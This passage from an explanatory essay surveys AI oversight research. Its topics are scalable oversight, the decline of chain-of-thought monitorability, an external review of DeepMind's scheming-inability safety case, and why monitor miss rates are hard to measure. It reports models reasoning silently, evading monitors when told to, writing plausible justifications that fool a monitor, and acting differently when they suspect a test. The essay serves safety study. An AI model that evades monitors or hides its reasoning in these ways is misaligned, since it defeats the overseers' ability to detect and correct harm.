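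Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. In one, developers could train agents on related tasks that people can mark, and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But people could check whether the skill had carried over only if they could mark the harder task. Also, if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict a bad measure.

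The other remedy is scalable oversight, such as a debate that splits the final judgment into smaller ones. Experts would disagree about some of these, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a hidden mistake. Splitting the judgment could still help if each smaller one were easier than the original, and Bowkis and colleagues regard that as an open question.

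Bowkis and colleagues argue convincingly for the direction of the effect but don't show its size. Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, and nobody has measured whether undetected errors are more common in agents' research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to find out. One is to give agents research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in the training data. Another is to have one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from AI, looks for them.

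### Reasoning that never reaches the page

An evaluator who can't judge a result may still learn something from how the generator reached it. Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers have other models check it for signs of trouble. This works best when a model can't do difficult reasoning without writing it down.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on tests that AISI runs before companies release their models. They found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were declining, some faster than they had expected. For instance, without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models could solve only problems that would take about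 six minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Other researchers have found a similar jump in *time horizon*, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model's horizon probably between 15 and 40 minutes. If the two estimates are comparable, the jump equals two to four years of growth at the earlier rate. The same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is rough because the model got nearly everything in their tests right.

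Suppose a good student with the right data would need 20 minutes to work out that the coating starts to leach in its tenth year. A model that can silently do only what the student does in six minutes would have to write down some of the calculation, where a monitor could read it, but GPT-6 Astra might not have to. Models that can work silently may not usually do so, and mathematics problems are only a rough guide to chemistry. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when a harmful act would be hard to hide or would need long reasoning. It also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at avoiding monitors when researchers tell them to.

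OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes by measuring how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, could do more without writing their reasoning down. Some changes to a model's design had the same effect. Later stages of training, including training on text written by other models, could give models more control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

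This will be difficult to reverse, because developers want pretraining to improve prediction. They could accept a weaker model to keep its reasoning visible, but competitors might not. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, that all leading developers publish how their models' silent reasoning improves with pretraining, as OpenAI has done. Tomek Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's study, said that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack, a technology news site.

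### A safety case that assumed oversight would work

Any company deciding how to use a model must also judge whether oversight works well enough. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four months of combined working time on an external review of that safety case, which they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

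DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled people. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. It based the high standard for stealth on a comparison with employees, who it argued cannot cause severe harm under ordinary company oversight unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding what they do.

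The reviewers looked for the evidence behind that comparison and found only a short paragraph about past experience with employees. They called it "an intuitive analogy". So the safety case assumed, without showing, that ordinary oversight works. Two software failures are evidence against that assumption. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software installation at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls let a harmful change through, though nobody was trying to hide anything.

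The comparison may also make AI systems look better than they are. They work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to read, and copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. The reviewers added that tests of a model's behaviour can't establish that it lacks a dangerous ability, a limit that Mahran's theorem also implies.

The review by Barrett and colleagues has limits. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a real decision or published it only as research. They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm. They praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it, and attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field.

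### Why the records give no miss rate

An evaluator's miss rate is the share of harmful designs that it accepts. Records from AI systems in use, like the known faults in human designs, include only the harms that somebody has found, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them. Even AISI's figure on how often models admit to cheating covers only detected cheating.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice, and a company could estimate the number of flaws in a program in a similar way. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so if they work independently, the second probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 100. Together they have found 80 and missed about 20. But if the program also contained 100 flaws that neither reviewer could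 detect, they would find the same 80 and the estimate would still be 100, although the true total would be 200. The method works only if the reviewers don't share blind spots, and AI models often do share them.

Simulations, like tests with planted flaws, have a known total, so the share a monitor misses can be measured. In one run by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it could also read the other model's full reasoning, it missed 51%, according to a Brazilian news report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This is surprising because reading a seller's private reasoning helped even a tiny monitor in the used-car experiment. OpenAI has not explained the result or published the number of records. Plausible justifications for harmful acts may have reassured the monitor. Both models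 came from the same family, so shared blind spots may also have contributed.

A miss rate measured in a simulation may not hold in ordinary use, partly because models often suspect they are being tested. In a November 2026 study of six models, OpenAI found that they wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In the sessions it examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the evaluator would have different violations to catch.
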